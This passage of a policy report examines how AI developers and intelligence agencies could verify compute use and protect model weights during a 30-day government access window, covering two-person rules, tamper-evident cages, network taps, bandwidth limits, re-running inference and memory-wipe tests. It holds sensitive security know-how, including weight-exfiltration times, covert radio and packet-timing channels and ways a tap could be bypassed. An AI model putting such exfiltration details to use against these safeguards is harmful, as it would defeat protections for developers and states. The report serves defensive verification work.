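Most research on combining such checks concerns treaties. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is about how rival states could check each other's data centres. One side, the *prover*, runs the machines, and the other, the *verifier*, wants evidence of what they do. Cankaya proposes that each side check the other with its own computers, and that they share only parts simple enough for both to inspect, such as glass fibre. Cankaya advises against trying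 to make a chip that both sides trust, because researchers have made malicious changes to a chip that were hardly detectable even with an electron microscope.

On government machines, the agency is the prover and the developer is the verifier. When officials query the developer's servers, the roles swap.

### Accredited rooms and two-person access

An accredited room is one that officials have approved for classified work, with controlled entry, alarms and usually a ban on personal electronics. Under a two-person rule, nobody goes near the server alone. These measures are the most direct defense against attacks like DDRop, which require a few minutes with an open machine. They also make it harder to carry the weights out on a drive, which no network check would detect.

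The rule's value to a developer depends on who the two people are. Two agency employees can stop one corrupt technician, but they offer little protection if the agency's leaders want the weights. To guard against the leaders, one of the two has to be the developer's own cleared employee or someone from a neutral body.

An intelligence agency already has suitable rooms, so the main extra cost is staff time. Keeping a developer's representative in the room for all 30 days would take 720 hours, or $108,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Putting two locks on the door, giving each side one key and calling the representative only when someone needs to go in would be much cheaper. Security clearances can take months, so the developer has to choose the representative long before the window opens.

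### Enclosures and cameras

A locked cage with numbered seals shows whether somebody has opened it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish this *tamper-evident* enclosure from a *tamper-responsive* one, which permanently disables the AI chip before an attacker can extract its keys. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, because a state that wants to hide its cheating will avoid leaving traces.

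That reasoning is weaker for stolen weights. If an auditor finds a broken seal on day 30, the developer has evidence of a theft but no way to undo it. A tamper-responsive enclosure would be better, though a false alarm could destroy expensive hardware. As a compromise, the agency could fit the cage door with a switch that cuts the server's power, which soon clears ordinary memory. A false alarm would then require only a restart and a new attestation check.

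Cameras are cheap, but footage from a classified room is probably classified, so the developer can't watch a live feed. Cankaya describes sensors that send the verifier only an alarm when they detect a violation. The agency could keep the footage for a cleared auditor and send the developer only a signal that the cage is open. Cankaya treats seals and cameras as helpful additions to guards, and doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-proof against a highly capable attacker.

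### Joint inspection

In a joint inspection, technicians from both sides open a server and compare it with the maker's photographs and parts list. They can find a circuit board under a memory module, an unlisted network card or a radio transmitter, but not a change inside a chip. The server is out of use for perhaps half a day and must then pass attestation again.

Treaty designs save effort by inspecting a random sample. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks that find no problems give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of items are bad, however many items there are. This suits a treaty because a state would probably have to cheat many times to gain much, and a single discovery could expose it.

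A thief needs only one compromised server. If an agency has 20 servers and somebody has tampered with one, opening five at random gives a 25% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires opening 19. The two sides should therefore use as few servers as the evaluation allows and inspect all of them, once before the developer releases a key and again at the end.

Sampling is still useful for cheap parts. The agency could buy spare memory modules and network cards, and the developer could pick a few at random to take apart in a laboratory. No one tampering with the shipment would know which parts the developer would choose.

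### Limits on outgoing data

A network limit doesn't prevent theft, but it can make theft too slow to finish. The time to copy *S* bytes at *R* bits per second is:

time = 8*S* / *R*

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second.

| What leaves | 1 kilobit/s | 1 megabit/s | 1 gigabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
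| Full weights, 1 terabyte | About 250 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
| Weights compressed to a quarter, 250 gigabytes | 63 years | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| A fine-tuning add-on, 1 gigabyte | 93 days | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds |
| A set of test prompts, 3 megabytes | 6.7 hours | 24 seconds | Under a second |

A limit of 1 megabit per second is too loose for a 30-day window if the thief compresses the model first. Storing 16-bit weights in 4 bits shrinks the model to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality, so the thief needs only 23 days to copy it out. Stealing only part of the model takes even less time. Half of a model's layers may be of little use alone, but a 1-gigabyte add-on could be valuable to someone who already has the base model.

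Making the compressed copy take 30 days to transfer would require a limit of about 770 kilobits per second. A cautious developer might ask for a tenth of that, 77 kilobits per second, so that at most 25 gigabytes could leave in 30 days.

Evaluators could still work under such a limit. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026) assumes about 250 bytes of traffic for each token, mostly the formatting around it, so 77 kilobits per second carries about 38 tokens a second. Plain text needs only around 4 bytes per token, which would allow about 2,400 tokens a second. If the evaluators sit inside the secure area, only their results need to leave, and a cleared person can carry those out after a review.

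The limiter should be a separate device outside the server, since an attacker who controls the server could switch off a limit in its software. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter using DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors. The prototype is a useful demonstration, but a DPU inside the server is a poor place for the only limit, because Eclypsium's attack on a model started from access to a DPU or a management controller.

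Data can also leave by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers holding these hidden channels below kilobits per second much more realistic than eliminating them, and recommends power-line filters and jamming. At 1 kilobit per second, 324 megabytes could escape in 30 days, which is too little to steal a terabyte of weights but enough to leak a set of classified prompts.

### Recording traffic with network taps

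A *network tap* copies the data crossing a link. In Cankaya's design, the tap hashes everything that goes in or out and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the original data. A splitter in the fibre gives both sides the same hashes, so the prover can recompute them and confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything else. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers that checks it. If the data is missing or doesn't match, the prover fails the check.

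For an agency's server, this would give an auditor the independent record needed to find transfers missing from the log. A tight limit on the link would keep outgoing files few enough for a cleared auditor to check them all.

A thief could also hide data in the timing of packets or in their headers, the addressing information around the contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would record traffic and remove these hidden channels. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

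Taps on a data centre's external links cost little compared with the hardware they monitor. Cankaya estimates that materials for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even if the site carried 100 times the expected traffic. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1. The Frankfurt stock exchange already uses 60 similar devices to record trading traffic.

These percentages don't apply to a small installation. By Cankaya's figures, 256 GPUs cost about $10 million, so a server with eight costs roughly $310,000. One percent of that is $3,100, which is less than the $5,000 budgeted for the main chip in a single tap. A tap is still a small expense for protecting a frontier model.

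Taps on the links between GPUs would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of what the data centre costs, and copper cables inside a rack are hard to tap at all. Treaty verifiers want these taps because they could reveal secret training, but a developer worried about theft mainly needs to watch the links that leave the secure area.

### Re-running part of the work

To check an answer, a second machine loads the declared weights, processes the same prompt with the same settings and compares the result. Cankaya adds the precaution of withholding the original answer from the second machine, so that it can't copy the answer if it is compromised.

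A second run can give a different answer even if no one has cheated. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. Cankaya records the number of requests processed together, the chip type, the software and how the model is divided among chips, so that a second machine can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, which is far smaller than a frontier model. Other methods allow small differences and test statistically whether the same model could have produced both answers.

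Re-running is most useful when officials query the developer's servers. It could reveal that the developer had used a different model from the one it declared, or that somebody had tampered with the weights in memory. A single check could expose a developer that used the wrong model throughout, but if it did so in only 1% of sessions, catching it with 95% confidence would again take about 300 checks. On an agency's machine, the developer could use the same method to confirm that outgoing files labelled as model answers contain no hidden weights, though this would not catch someone who copied the weights by another route.

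Repeating 300 of 10,000 average sessions adds about 3% to the computing bill. The bigger drawback is that the second machine also needs the weights, which gives thieves another target. Cankaya would put the work in a small isolated area inside the prover's own data centre, with separate computers trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party. A result could leave only if all of them agreed. In a simpler version for a 30-day review, an official would visit the developer, watch a spare server load the declared model, and choose the prompts to repeat.

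A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid the second copy. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data used. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. If proving time grows with model size as it has so far, a model 100 times larger would need about 8,000 seconds per proof, and eight GPUs could produce 300 proofs in three and a half days. That would fit in the window, but a long cyber exercise involves far more than 2,048 tokens, and current proofs don't reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly.

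A mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because somebody may have recorded the wrong settings or a component may have failed. The two sides should agree in advance how to investigate mismatches, since an argument over one could use up much of a 30-day window.

### Designs and working tools

The broadest survey of these methods is *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special hardware in data centres and a separate facility that both sides have checked. The shared facility is the most useful idea for government access, because developers and agencies could inspect it once and use it for many evaluations.

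Petrie and Aarne propose building the checks into the hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) combine a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor", an auditable chip that monitors an AI chip and enforces agreed rules. They guess that developers would accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. They estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. An agency needs only a few machines, so it could avoid waiting for older chips to be displaced, but it would still have to wait the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for changing the chip designs.

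Practical work is on a much smaller scale. In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the startup Lucid Computing describes fitting its tools to two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The institute's independent red team will attack the system over an 18-month project and publish the results, including failures. The planned attacks include false attestation reports, hidden network routes and physical tampering, which makes the test unusually relevant to government access. The project has not produced results yet, and Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

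In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design says it is building a pilot that combines taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It has also tested a way to show that a machine is empty. The verifier sends a starting number, and the machine fills its memory with values calculated from that number. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them. A machine that answers correctly has no room left for a hidden model.

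Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports that the method filled over 1,900 megabytes of a Raspberry Pi's 2 gigabytes. Based on tests on server hardware with H200s, the firm estimates that the method would take 43 minutes for the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, and over 24 hours if the tray's disks were included. An agency could remove the disks and run this test on day 31. The test would give the developer better evidence than a signed deletion record, but only about that machine.

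| Design or tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's treaty architecture | A draft design, and exact re-running of one small model | A complete system, and a secure way to install and power the taps |
| The Secure Gateway Device | A detailed design | A working device |
| Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG | A design and a research plan | The finished processor and enclosure |
| Lucid Computing's testbed | A test plan, a host and an independent red team | Test results |
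| Amodo Design's tools | Prototype taps and limiters, and memory-wipe tests | A finished pilot that outsiders have attacked |

Lucid also summarises Amodo's assessment of the field, which rates physical security and the secure installation of taps as "not on track" and reports that adversarial testing of re-running has not started. The physical security rating is less worrying for an access window than for a treaty, because intelligence agencies are used to guarding a single room, whereas a treaty might cover hundreds of thousands of chips run by a hostile state. The installation problem still applies to an access window, because a tap protects the developer only if all the traffic passes through it.

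### Which additions to choose

| Priority | Queries to the developer's servers | Dedicated environment | Government machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Re-run a sample of answers | Two locks, with one key for each side | Two locks, with one key for each side |
| 2 | Have an official watch the declared model load | Limit and tap the outgoing link | Remove the outgoing link, or limit and tap it |
| 3 | | Inspect every server | Inspect every server |
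| 4 | | Re-run a sample of answers | Put an alarm on the cage |
| 5 | | Wipe and test the memory at the end | Wipe and test the memory at the end |

The list for queries doesn't limit outgoing data because the developer already has the weights. If the prompts are secret, the agency should move to a dedicated environment because it can't control the rooms or cables around the developer's ordinary servers.

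The locks come first for the other two forms of access because the remaining measures depend on them. Someone alone with the server could bypass the tap, install a circuit board after the inspection or leave with a drive. Re-running ranks higher in a dedicated environment if the developer owns the building, because the agency then has more reason to doubt which model is answering. Re-running isn't on the list for government machines because the agency can check its own copy of the model there.

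An agency may refuse to let any outsider, including a developer's representative, into a classified room. Its own staff would then guard the server, install the tap and report on the seals, so the developer would again be relying on the agency's word. A developer unwilling to accept that should offer query access or a dedicated environment instead.
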